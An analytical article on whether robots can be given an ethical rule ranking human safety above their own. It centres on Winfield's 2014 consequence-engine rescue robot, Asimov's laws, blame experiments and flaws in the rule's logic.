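# Can a robot be given an ethical rule that puts human outcomes above its own safety?

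## Robot safety, robot ethics and Asimov's ranking

Machine ethics is the study of how to make a machine's own choices follow ethical principles. In one of its simplest test cases, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground without noticing it, and a nearby robot detects both the person and the hole. If the robot stays where it is, it comes to no harm and the person falls in. If it drives into the person's path, the two may collide before the person reaches the edge. The collision could damage the robot and bruise the person, but it would prevent the fall.

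In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) considered this case for a robot with four possible moves, scoring the danger of each to the robot and the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Standing still or turning left leaves the robot at 0 and the person at 10. Going straight ahead puts both in the hole. Turning right causes a low-speed collision, which scores 4 for each. A robot that chose by its own scores alone would stand still or turn left, and the person would fall. The three roboticists instead proposed that the robot should take an action that is safe for itself if the person is equally safe whatever it does, and otherwise take the action that leaves the person least unsafe. Under this priority rule, the outcome for the person determines which actions remain open, and the robot's own safety counts only in choosing among those. The same group built the rule into a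 small laboratory robot in 2014.

### Two meanings of "safety"

The word "safety" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. A robot's own safety is its freedom from damage. A safety constraint is a built-in limit that protects people from the robot, such as collision avoidance or an emergency stop. The same behaviour usually serves both, because a robot that never bumps into anyone is also less likely to break. Standing still beside the hole, for example, keeps the robot undamaged and satisfies its safety constraints.

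To make the rescue, the robot turns right, which raises the danger to itself from 0 to 4 and sends it into a person's path, something collision avoidance is meant to prevent. Alan Winfield, the Bristol roboticist who led the 2014 work, wrote in an article for Robohub, a robotics news site, that when software screens out a robot's "bad" actions, "bad" can mean unsafe, unethical, or forbidden by a standard such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. A deliberate collision at the edge of a hole might be ethically right but still be unsafe and forbidden by such a standard.

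Of the two overrides, sacrificing the robot gets most of the attention, and it is probably the easier one to accept. A robot is property, and few people would let someone break a leg to avoid a repair bill. Allowing the robot to override a safety constraint is more serious. If the robot has misjudged the person's path, or the person was about to turn away, the rule causes a collision with someone who was in no danger. A robot with ordinary collision avoidance and no rescue rule would not have hit that person.

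### Asimov's three laws

The idea of a robot that puts people before itself comes from fiction. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov formulated three laws for his imaginary robots in 1940, together with his editor John W. Campbell, and first published all three in the short story "Runaround" (1942). In paraphrase:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
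2. A robot must obey the orders people give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The "unless" clauses rank the laws, with preventing harm to people first, obedience second and the robot's own safety last. As worded, the ranking is strict, so no gain on a lower-ranked concern can make up for any loss on a higher one. A robot whose owner has told it to wait by the door must leave the door to help the person at the hole, however much the owner minds and however expensive the robot is. Real designers have found this less obvious. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) asked whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid when that delays its owner's tasks, and whether the owner should be able to choose the setting, but they left both questions open.

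The First Law's clause about inaction matters as much as the order of the laws, because it gives the robot a duty to step in. Without it, a robot could obey the First Law by keeping its distance from everyone, and it would need no ethics beyond safety constraints. The clause also creates a conflict within the First Law, which the ranking cannot settle because both duties have the same rank. A robot that knocks a person away from a hole injures them slightly, while a robot that holds back lets them come to greater harm. Winfield and his co-authors saw a close match between their rule and the First Law, and they resolved the conflict by comparing outcomes, so that a collision is acceptable when it prevents greater harm.

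Asimov's own robots did much the same. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as thought experiments in engineering design and cited an example from the first one. The robot Robbie snatches a little girl out of the way of a tractor so fast that he knocks the breath out of her, having judged this the lesser harm. In a later novel, harm through action generally outweighs harm through inaction if other things are roughly equal, a rule that does not appear in the wording of the First Law.

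Asimov's stories are largely about the laws going wrong, which matters to anyone citing the laws as a design for real robots. He wrote, in a passage that Clarke quotes, that the laws were just ambiguous enough to supply the conflicts he needed for new plots. The plot of "Runaround", for example, depends on the ranking. Two men send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a place where a toxic gas could destroy it. The order was weak, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* notes that this valuable robot had a strengthened Third Law. Speedy approaches until the danger outweighs the order, retreats until the order outweighs the danger, and ends up circling. The men break the deadlock by putting their own lives at risk, which triggers the First Law.

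Speedy gets stuck because the laws in the story act like forces of varying strength rather than a strict ranking, so a strong concern for self-protection can balance a weak order. Under the laws as written, the order would have won. Speedy would have gone into the gas and quite possibly not come back, for an errand nobody had thought important enough to stress. A strict ranking therefore prevents this particular deadlock, but it sometimes means losing an expensive machine for very little. Allen, Wallach and Smit described the same choice in engineering terms, as one between treating an ethical requirement as a hard constraint, which the machine must never violate, and treating it as a soft one, which can stretch in pursuit of other goals.

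Another story tests the clause on inaction. People at a research station have to work for short periods in gamma radiation that does them little harm, but the robots keep "rescuing" them. Officials obtain robots whose First Law lacks the inaction clause. This stops the rescues but, as Clarke explains, creates a new hazard. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then be free not to catch it.

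### Machine ethics and robot ethics

Asimov's laws are an early, fictional example of machine ethics, which is ethics for robots. Robot ethics here means ethics for the people who design, sell and use robots. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, described the two as closely related but judged robot ethics much more urgent. A large community is already working on standards and policy for robot ethics. Machine ethics remains basic research by a small group of scholars, and Winfield knew of no ethical robot in real-world use in 2025. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight research databases and followed up related work by the same researchers. They found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, many of which were software with no body.

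How much ethics does a machine need before the word applies to it? The most widely used answer comes from the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), who called the subject "robot ethics" but meant what this section calls machine ethics. Moor distinguished four kinds of agent:

- Ethical impact agents have good or bad effects on people, whether anyone intended them or not. A digital watch counts, if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
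- Implicit ethical agents have safety or security considerations in their design. Examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and a cockpit device that warns pilots when they are near the ground.
- Explicit ethical agents apply general principles to the situation in front of them and work out what to do, including when the principles conflict. Moor placed Asimov's robots here.
- Full ethical agents make such judgements and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. The prime example is a normal adult human.

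Winfield's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015) classifies a robot that stops when somebody walks in front of it as an implicit agent. It argues that the 2014 rescue robot is an explicit one, because that robot predicts the consequences of its actions and uses a rule to choose between them. This seems generous. Moor asked for sensitive decisions across a variety of situations, and in 2009 he still regarded a sophisticated explicit agent as something found only in films and books. A robot with one rule about one kind of hazard is explicit in form but has very little ethical range. Winfield acknowledged this by answering the question in his title with "not very".

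Still, much of the practical disagreement is about the line between implicit and explicit agents. Collision avoidance is uncontroversial, but people disagree about whether a robot should also have a principle that can override it.

### What kind of ethics, and where it comes from

A designer who wants an explicit agent has to decide what its ethical principle should be about, such as consequences or duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on the consequences of the act itself or of something related to it, such as the motive behind it. Duty-based, or deontological, ethics judges an act by whether it conforms to moral rules or duties. In the example of the hole, a consequentialist favours the collision because a bruise is less harmful than a fall. For a deontologist, the answer depends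 on which duties apply. A duty to help people in danger favours the collision, but a duty never to strike anyone rules it out, and if both apply, someone has to rank them.

The priority rule has features of both duty-based and consequentialist ethics. It looks like a duty because it is a fixed instruction with a fixed order of concerns, but it ranks predicted outcomes. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield consulted, classed the 2014 robot as consequentialist and called it ethical in a limited sense, since it takes account of one kind of moral consideration. Its consequentialism is unusual, though, because a priority rule never adds damage to the robot and harm to the person into one total. The familiar kind adds up all the effects of an action, so damage to the robot would count for something, if only as a cost to its owner.

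Winfield's practical reason for starting with consequences was that a robot can estimate them by simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot with duties or virtues. Tolmeijer and colleagues were less sure that consequences are easier to program. In real situations, it is often unclear beforehand what all the consequences will be, there are rival ways to measure well-being, and the calculation may take too long. In their view, rules look simpler to program until exceptions accumulate or two rules conflict.

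*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) introduced the labels that most researchers use for the ways of putting ethics into a machine. In a top-down approach, people decide on the principles and program them in. The machine's behaviour is then predictable, but the programmer may lose part of a loose human principle's meaning when turning it into code. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples, and may learn the wrong lesson or cope badly with cases unlike those in its training. Hybrid approaches combine the two. The priority rule is top-down, although Winfield's 2025 talk uses the top-down and bottom-up labels the other way round. Delphi, a language model, is a good example of the bottom-up approach. It learned from 1.7 million human moral judgements, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

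### The main views

Informed people disagree sharply about whether to give real robots a priority rule. Some think engineers should build the rule in. In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), Winfield made the moral case for this by asking whether people who can build even minimally ethical robots are morally compelled to do so. Researchers who take the approach of *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) want proof that a robot will follow its rule before anyone relies on it. Some critics reject the rule entirely because they think ethics depends too much on context and judgement to fit into if-then statements. Others would keep robots safe and leave the ethics to the people who build and deploy them, a view best known from Murphy and Woods's *Beyond Asimov* (2009). A more recent proposal is for learned models to apply a robot constitution, a list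 of principles in ordinary language, whenever they control a robot.

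## The case for building the rule in

Winfield wrote in an introductory book on robotics that robots cannot be ethical. About two years later, in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he announced that he had completely changed his mind. He credited Michael Fisher, a long-term collaborator who had kept arguing that the problem deserved serious thought. By then Winfield also had a method in mind. A robot that simulates its next possible actions to protect itself could use the same simulation to find the action that does least harm to a person nearby. He has since changed his mind again about whether anyone should build such robots, but his writing from 2013 to 2016 is still a clear statement of the case for building them.

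### Harm through inaction

A robot with only safety constraints could have a perfect safety record and still stand by during a fall it could easily have prevented.

Winfield and colleagues opened their 2014 paper by saying that robots will need to be "more than just safe" for people to trust them. They drew on *Moral Machines* (2009), by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, who thought that machines were becoming so complex that they would have to make moral decisions themselves. A multipurpose machine may work out of reach of its designers and owners, who then can't decide for it. To minimise harm, Wallach and Allen argued, the machine must have some representation of the harm its actions could cause and use it to choose what to do. They accepted that a word like "knowledge" might apply to a machine only metaphorically.

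Their argument concerns the consequences of a machine's actions, and a person's fall into a hole that the robot did not dig is not obviously one of those. Winfield's method covers this case almost by accident, because the simulator treats standing still as one more action. It predicts the result and records a 10 for the person, the same score as if the robot had pushed them in, so harm that the robot allows is measured on the same scale as harm that it causes. Someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it will object, though even they would probably agree that a bystander should accept a few scratches to stop a serious fall.

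### Hazards that nobody listed

Safety engineers normally try to analyse every hazard a robot could meet and build in limits to deal with each one. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, proposed that the robot instead model hazards itself as they arose, starting from whatever its sensors detected. In principle, it could then respond safely to a hazard its designers had never considered, in a place they had never seen.

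Winfield attached two conditions: the robot must be able to perceive the hazard, and its simulator must be able to test how the robot's actions would affect it. These conditions remove much of the promise. A simulator that represents falls and collisions can handle a hole in an unexpected place, but not a live cable or a pan of hot oil unless somebody has specified that electricity and heat injure people. Designers therefore still have to list the kinds of harm, but not every arrangement of people and objects that might lead to one. This remains a strong argument, because a fairly small number of kinds of harm can arise from endless arrangements.

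He also argued that a robot would lose nothing by having the simulator. In the basic design, the simulator only removes actions from the set that the robot's ordinary controller chooses from. If it removes a safe action by mistake, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be. If it fails to remove an unsafe one, the robot does no worse than it would without a simulator.

This reassurance fails when both mistakes happen together, because the simulator could then remove the safe action that the controller would have picked and leave a dangerous one. It also fails once engineers add the priority rule, which can override collision avoidance because of a mistaken prediction.

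### The "ethical zombie"

Winfield argued in the World Economic Forum talk that a robot can act ethically without being conscious, although many people assume otherwise. He said his robot behaves ethically because somebody programmed it to, not because it chooses to. He called it an "ethical zombie", after the philosophers' term for a being that behaves like a person but has no inner experience. Winfield (2016), in *Could we make a moral machine?*, described this as the biggest lesson of the work and a surprise to him. It meant nobody had to wait for a major breakthrough in artificial intelligence.

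Wallach and Allen had similarly set aside the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. They wrote that engineers still have to work out "how to get artificial agents to act as if they are moral agents".

This seems right for the person at the hole, since a rescue is worth just as much to them if the rescuer has no motives. But Winfield acknowledged on Robohub that the robot also cannot choose how to behave or justify a decision afterwards. Its inability to choose matters most when the rule gives a bad answer. A human rescuer may notice that the hole is only painted on the ground, or that the person is a stunt performer, and stop. The robot will carry on unless its designers thought of that case.

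People may also be less willing to accept the robot because it lacks a mind. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), ran nine studies and concluded that people do not want machines making such decisions, partly because machines lack a complete mind. Their cases came from driving, law, medicine and the military, where decisions are usually more serious than whether to step into somebody's path, so it is unclear how far the aversion extends to a simple rescue.

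### A modest claim and a narrow job

The 2014 paper called the robot "minimally ethical" and did not suggest that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. In *On internal models part 2*, a blog post about the results, Winfield (2014) repeated the disclaimer and added that "even minimally ethical robots could be useful".

Reilly-Cooper's view that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration explains what "minimally" means. She reasoned that any plausible moral theory must give consequences some weight, even if it also gives weight to other things. If so, the robot's comparison is morally relevant whichever theory is correct. Her argument does not support the much stronger claim that the robot can choose "the right action all things considered". The robot's scores leave out considerations such as consent, fairness and promises.

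Whether one kind of consideration is enough depends on the job. A robot that patrols a building site to keep people out of open trenches needs to deal with falls and collisions, but it will rarely need to weigh a promise. On this view, a robot with a narrow job needs only the ethics relevant to that job, and it would be a mistake to withhold a useful rule until philosophers agree on a complete moral theory.

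This argument has two difficulties. First, people complicate even a narrow job. A worker may be climbing into the trench on purpose to fix a pump, and then a "rescue" is a nuisance or worse. Second, the argument is hard to combine with the one from *Moral Machines*. Wallach and Allen were worried about multipurpose machines working far from anyone who could supervise them, and a narrow ethics is least likely to be enough for those machines. But the narrower the job, the easier it is to list the hazards in advance and put up a fence instead. The best candidates for the rule are therefore robots between these extremes, which move around enough to meet hazards in unplanned places but do work in which physical injury is nearly the only moral issue. The robot on the building site might qualify, as might one that carries supplies around a hospital.

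### Do people blame a robot for standing by?

Winfield thought there was a good chance that users would trust a minimally ethical robot more. Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people blame a robot for failing to act.

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first comparison of people's moral judgements about human and robot agents, based on two online experiments with 316 participants. In the story, a version of the trolley problem, a runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing.

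*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), by Malle, Scheutz and two co-authors, reports three further experiments that added drawings of the agent. In the first (633 people), the asymmetry appeared for a mechanical-looking robot, but people judged a humanoid robot with an identical description much as they judged a human. The asymmetry disappeared when the wording drew attention to the miner who would die. The second experiment, the largest with 941 people, did not replicate the effect. The third, with 423 people and a story about dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks, found a weaker version of it.

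Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, tested for the pattern in Japan, where an earlier study by Komatsu had not found it. They first gave the train story to 503 people in Japan. They then gave a second story, in which stopping the train drops a worker to his death, to people in Japan and the United States at the same time. The final analysis of the second story included 712 Japanese and 422 American participants. The table gives the average blame rating for each experiment with a reported average, on a slider from no blame to the most blame possible.

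| Experiment | Human acted | Human did nothing | Robot acted | Robot did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment, mechanical robot, neutral wording | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, picture of mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
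| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and US | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In every row, participants blame the robot more than the human for doing nothing. People usually cite this finding, and it holds up reasonably well, although the effect is small and the American sample in the last row did not show it reliably on its own. Across American studies with more than 3,000 participants, the difference between the human and robot patterns averaged about a quarter of a standard deviation.

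The public is less forgiving of an idle robot than of an idle human, but that doesn't mean people want robots to step in. In both experiments by Komatsu and colleagues, people blamed the robot more for acting than for standing by, and in the second the gap was large (42.4 for acting against 23.7 for standing by). The other half of the 2015 result, that people expect robots to make the sacrifice, has held up less well. When Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed data from the first of the 2015 experiments, 73.5% of participants had called the intervention permissible for a robot and 65.4% for a human, a difference that chance could easily explain. In their own second experiment, Americans judged it about equally permissible for both, while Japanese participants were more permissive towards the robot.

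People's judgements follow different patterns in other scenarios. In *AI in the Sky*, people considered a drone strike on terrorists that would endanger a child, and more than 80% said that the agent should launch, whether it was a human pilot or a machine. According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, participants in that study blamed the human far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the machines about equally for either. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* recounts a study of rescue at sea that is closer to the priority rule. Participants disapproved when a rescue robot saved two drunk people who had caused the accident and left a single innocent victim, yet they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. The priority rule compares injuries without considering fault, so a robot that followed it could easily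 meet the same disapproval. Bonnefon, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* (2025), cited two recent papers that together contain more than 20 studies as a sign of how much work a satisfying theory of such judgements will take.

The main problem with using these experiments to support the rule is that most involve killing one person to save others. At the hole, the rescue kills nobody, and the person who gets bruised is the one saved from the fall. People would probably favor that kind of intervention more, but the mine experiments did not test it. The best support for Winfield's hope about trust is a side result of Malle and Scheutz's first experiment. They also asked how far people would trust the agent, rely on it and so on, and agents that intervened got better ratings than agents that did not.

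### From "can be built" to "should be built"

In 2013 Winfield argued that people who could build ethical robots would be obliged to. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) asked in their slides, in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, why anyone would choose to build amoral systems. They supported the point with a sentence from *Moral Machines*, in which Wallach and Allen prefer advanced autonomous systems that rank their options by moral criteria to systems that ignore moral issues. Winfield and Vanderelst were more careful in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, and said only that robots should "arguably" be explicitly ethical.

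The word "amoral" is misleading, because a robot that stops when someone steps in front of it already reflects a moral decision by its designers. The real comparison is between a robot with the rule and a cautious robot plus whatever else would keep people out of the hole, such as a fence or a loud alarm. That choice is harder than one between the rule and a robot built with no thought for people's welfare. The four moves in the original example also leave out a shouted warning, which would often prevent the fall without a collision.

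Winfield himself raised a different objection, which he called an ethical Pandora's box. If a robot has some moral agency, people might think that it should have rights or responsibilities. The worry about rights seems weak for a zombie. The worry about responsibility is more serious, because most participants in the blame experiments were willing to blame the robot itself. Only about a quarter to a third of those in the American studies rejected the idea, often because they held its programmers responsible. A manufacturer might be content for the public to blame the machine. Winfield believed that the benefits far outweighed these hazards and that the hazards could be minimised.

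It is also unclear what the duty requires. Winfield said in 2013 that we should "try and build" ethical robots. As a call for research, this is hard to fault, since the possible benefit is large and a laboratory trial with a second robot in the person's place puts nobody at risk. Installing the rule in a robot that works among people is a much bigger step. Justifying it would require showing that the rescues prevent more harm than the mistaken collisions cause, and that a fence or an alarm would not work as well. Nothing Winfield published from 2013 to 2016 shows this.

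## The 2014 robot that simulated a rescue

Christian Blum, a PhD student visiting Bristol from the Humboldt University of Berlin, programmed the rescue robot in the first half of 2014, with help from Wenguo Liu. He used e-pucks, research robots about the size of a hockey puck. One, named A after Asimov, could predict the results of its actions. The others were proxy humans, robots that played the part of people. Winfield and colleagues called the first proxy H and later added a second, H2, for a harder test.

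Only robot A had a consequence engine, a component that simulates each possible action, scores the results and changes which action the robot selects.

### Inside the consequence engine

A conventional robot repeats a simple loop, in which it senses its surroundings, plans an action and carries it out. The consequence engine runs beside that loop. Without the engine the robot would still work normally, but it couldn't test an action before taking it. Each cycle of the engine goes like this:

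1. A tracking system supplies the position and heading of the robot and of every other moving agent nearby. The simulator starts from that arrangement.
2. The simulator plays out one action for a fixed time. It contains a model of the surroundings, hazards included, and a copy of the robot's own control program, so the simulated robot dodges obstacles much as the real one would. It then resets and plays out the next action from the same starting point.
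3. The engine gives each outcome a danger score from 0 to 10 for the robot and another for each of the other agents.
4. A separate layer of logic applies the ethical rule to the scores.
5. The robot's controller receives the result and picks an action.

The simulator uses a crude model of the other agent, which assumes that H will keep moving in a straight line at its present speed. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, called this a "ballistic" model and added that the robot treats the other agent by default as unaware of the danger. The rescue depends on that assumption, because a person who had seen the hole would walk round it.

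In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield described the engine as a governor, which rules out actions but never selects one. This fits a robot avoiding a hole, where the engine rules out one or two bad moves and leaves the rest open. It fits a rescue less well, because if the engine rules out every action except driving into somebody's path, it in effect determines what the robot does.

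### The time budget

The engine had to finish a full cycle every half-second to keep up with moving robots. Its simulator, an open-source program called Stage, ran at about 600 times real time, so each cycle allowed 300 seconds of simulated time. The team simulated each action 10 seconds ahead, so the robot could test about 30 actions before it had to choose.

In 10 seconds a proxy human covered 0.7 metres and robot A could cover at most 1 metre. (That makes A's top speed 0.1 metres per second. The 2014 paper also gives a figure of 1.0, which looks like a slip.)

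The further ahead the robot looked, the fewer actions it could test. With a 20-second look-ahead, it could test only 15. Long look-aheads would be a problem even with unlimited computing power, as Blum, Winfield and Hafner explained in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018). Prediction errors grow with time, and if the simulation runs for long enough, nearly every action ends in danger. A robot that tried to avoid all those dangers would be paralysed, because no action would be acceptable.

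Whether the simulation runs fast enough also depends on how simple the robots are. Winfield mentioned a much more complex humanoid, ECCE-Robot, whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. A 10-second look-ahead would take about 40 seconds, too long to stop the person from falling into the hole.

The team defined 30 actions by laying a 6 × 5 grid of points over a square metre around the hole and the robot's destination. Each action was a drive to one of those points, some of which were inside the hole. A grid over the whole arena would have produced too many actions to simulate. Robot A rarely had to finish an action, because it could head for one point for half a second and then switch to another. Its path could therefore be much smoother than if it had driven all the way to each point.

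### Working through the rule

The rule is easier to follow in the original example of the hole, with its four actions. Winfield and colleagues scored them like this:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
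| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule returns the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it returns the action or actions that leave the person least unsafe.

Here the person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They are not all equal, so the "otherwise" branch applies. The lowest score is 4, for ahead right, so the rule returns that action alone and the robot drives into the person's path. The robot's own scores did not affect this result, so the rule would have returned the same action even if the collision had scored 10 for the robot.

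Suppose instead that the person is too far away for the robot to reach. They now score 10 whatever the robot does. The rule's term for this is "equally safe", although the person is in equal danger in every case. The robot then protects itself by avoiding the hole, which is sensible because wrecking the robot would not help anyone.

The rule only compares the person's scores with each other, so only their order matters. A collision could score 7 instead of 4 without changing the result. *From robot swarms to ethical robots* (Winfield, 2015) labels the top of the scale "very dangerous" instead of "fatal", the 2014 paper's label, but this doesn't affect the rule either.

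The size of the scores matters if they are added together. In his 2025 talk, Winfield explained that the robot chose ahead right because that action had the "lowest combined outcome values". The totals are 10, 20, 8 and 10, so adding gives the right answer in this case, but it is a different rule from putting the human first. A robot about to slide into the hole might be able to save itself only by swerving into a bystander. If swerving scored 4 for each of them, the total would be 8. Falling in would score 10 for the robot and 0 for the bystander, a total of 10. A robot that minimised the total would therefore hit the bystander to save itself, which a priority rule is supposed to prevent.

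### A missing tie-break

The written rule also has a gap. Suppose a robot is near the hole and a person stands safely to one side. The robot can stop (0 for the robot, 0 for the person), bump into the person (4 and 4) or drive into the hole (10 and 0).

The person's scores are 0, 4 and 0. They are not all equal, so the "otherwise" branch applies again and returns both actions that leave the person at 0, stopping and driving into the hole. The rule does not distinguish between them, because only its other branch mentions the robot's safety. In the basic design that Winfield described, the robot's controller then picks from the approved actions according to the robot's task, which usually means getting closer to its destination. If the destination is on the far side of the hole, the robot drives in and wrecks itself without helping anyone.

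This case is not rare, because the "otherwise" branch runs whenever the robot's possible actions differ at all in how they affect the person, and they differ whenever the robot is close enough to bump into somebody. A comment in the original pseudocode labels this branch "ethical action", but it would also handle much ordinary collision avoidance. A robot that followed the pseudocode literally would stop protecting itself whenever a person was close enough to bump into.

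As written, the rule doesn't match Asimov's Third Law, on self-protection, although Winfield wrote on his blog that it appeared to match both that law and the First. In this example stopping conflicts with neither of the higher laws, so Asimov's robot would protect itself and stop. The roboticists surely intended their robot to do the same, and the rule is easy to fix by having the robot select, from the actions that are best for the person, those that are safest for itself. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* does this with an explicit order of priority.

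The branch of the rule that protects the robot has a smaller gap. It returns "safe actions", so if the person is equally safe under every action but each one carries some risk to the robot, the rule, taken literally, returns nothing. Winfield had seen this problem in the version of the engine that protected only the robot, and suggested giving the controller the "least unsafe" options instead. In the rule, that phrase applies only to the person.

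### What the robot actually computed

On the real robot, the team used potential functions instead of the literal if-then rule, because they needed a formula to score all 30 actions. A potential function gives every point in the arena a number, like height on a map, and the robot moves towards the points with the best numbers.

One potential function attracted robot A to its destination. A second, stronger one attracted it to another robot only when the simulation predicted that robot would be in danger. Winfield and colleagues noted that this extra attraction was not strictly necessary but made A react much faster. The engine was therefore actively pulling A towards the rescue as well as ruling out actions.

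*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, which Winfield co-wrote, describes the scoring more fully. Each action's score was a weighted sum of how close it took A to its destination, whether it put A in danger, whether it left a proxy human in danger, and how close it took A to the proxy humans. Robot A then took the action with the highest score.

Weighted sums normally let enough progress towards the destination make up for some danger to a person. The team prevented this by choosing weights that reproduced the rule's veto. Blum and colleagues did the same in a later robot with the same kind of engine. They typically subtracted 100 times the largest ordinary score from any dangerous action, so no amount of progress could make up for the penalty.

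Some invented weights show how this supplies the missing tie-break. Suppose progress towards the destination adds at most 1 point, danger to the robot subtracts 100 and danger to a person subtracts 10,000. In the example with the bystander, stopping scores about 0, driving into the hole scores at best −99, and bumping into the person scores about −10,100. The robot therefore stops. The written rule leaves this case open, but the scoring resolves it because danger to the robot has its own penalty.

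The robot was probably better than its rule. The trials tested a scoring formula whose weights imitate a strict ranking, so they provide little evidence about the five lines of pseudocode in the paper. An engineer who copied those lines into another robot would also copy the gap, and could not discover it from the published results.

### The hole and the single rescue

The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a hole 60 centimetres square that existed only in software. In the baseline trial, robot A was alone, and the team placed its destination so that the direct route crossed the hole. The engine penalised actions that led into the hole, and A drove round it and reached its destination every time.

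The team then added H. They programmed H to drive straight ahead and avoid obstacles, and pointed it at the hole, which it could not detect. In a typical run, A set off along its usual route. About four seconds in, its engine predicted that H would fall, and A turned to intercept. It reached H less than two seconds later. H veered away, and A returned to its route and arrived at its destination after just under 15 seconds.

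A diverted H in every run, but the paper does not give the number of runs, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is. Still, the result does not seem to be an accident of the set-up, because proxy humans that A failed to intercept in the later trial did end up in the hole.

A rescued H by getting close enough to trigger H's infrared obstacle avoidance, so H turned away by itself and A didn't have to knock it aside. In the table of scores, 4 stands for a collision, but Winfield said in 2025 that in practice it meant "simple obstacle avoidance", with no collision.

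The controversial part of a priority rule is that it lets a robot override its collision avoidance and deliberately run into someone. Robot A did not do this in the trial. It also had infrared collision avoidance, and the paper does not mention switching it off for the rescue. A took very little risk, since a near miss at 10 centimetres per second is unlikely to damage an e-puck. The trial showed that a robot can predict another agent's accident and get in the way in time. That was an achievement, and the hard part technically, but it did not involve a robot sacrificing itself or striking a person for their own good.

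### Two proxy humans at once

Winfield recalled on his blog that the team felt the paper needed more than "we built it and it works just fine". They added a second proxy human, H2, and sent both proxy humans toward the hole from equal distances, so that A would detect the two dangers at about the same time.

Winfield and colleagues ran this trial 33 times and reported that robot A rescued one proxy human in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It therefore saved at least one in about 58% of runs, and 22 of the 66 proxy humans overall.

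In 14 runs A rescued neither proxy human, although Winfield said there was clearly time to rescue one. The videos showed that A would start towards one, turn towards the other almost immediately, and lose too much time to reach either. Winfield called this dithering. In one failed run A had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds, was still undecided at 7.6 seconds and had missed its chance by 10.5 seconds. It then turned round and carried on to its destination.

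The team took a while to work out the cause, Winfield told Create Digital, an engineering magazine. The engine recalculated everything from scratch every half-second, kept no record of its previous choice, and gave no extra weight to finishing a rescue that A had already begun. Because H and H2 were equally far from the hole, the two rescues scored almost the same, and a slight change in anyone's position could change which one scored higher.

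The rescuer also dithered when Winfield's group repeated the test with humanoid robots. In three of five runs, it set off towards one proxy human and then switched to the other. Winfield described it as "pathologically indecisive".

### Rescue by noise

Winfield and colleagues attributed A's successes to noise, because the dilemma was perfectly balanced only in theory. Real robots never start from exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment. In some runs one proxy human came into danger slightly earlier, and because the engine updated only twice a second, A could start that rescue before it detected the other danger. Once A had turned one proxy human away, the problem was the same as in the single rescue, and three times it had just enough time to reach the other as well.

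The 58% therefore largely reflects how uneven the starting conditions happened to be, and does not measure how well the robot handles dilemmas. If the team had lined up the robots more precisely, A would probably have done worse.

They could have programmed a way to choose between H and H2, but decided not to, partly because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. The second reason is only half convincing. Whether to save a child before an adult is a question for ethics, but A's problem was that it didn't stick to either choice, and fixing that requires no view about whose life matters more. A robot that tossed a coin and stuck to the result would treat H and H2 equally. If it were as reliable as A was with a single proxy human, it would have saved at least one of them in every one of the 33 runs.

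Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* had already described a way to break such ties. In a passage that a reader quoted in a comment on Winfield's post, a modern robot facing two courses of action that would cause equal misery picks one at random and follows it without further hesitation.

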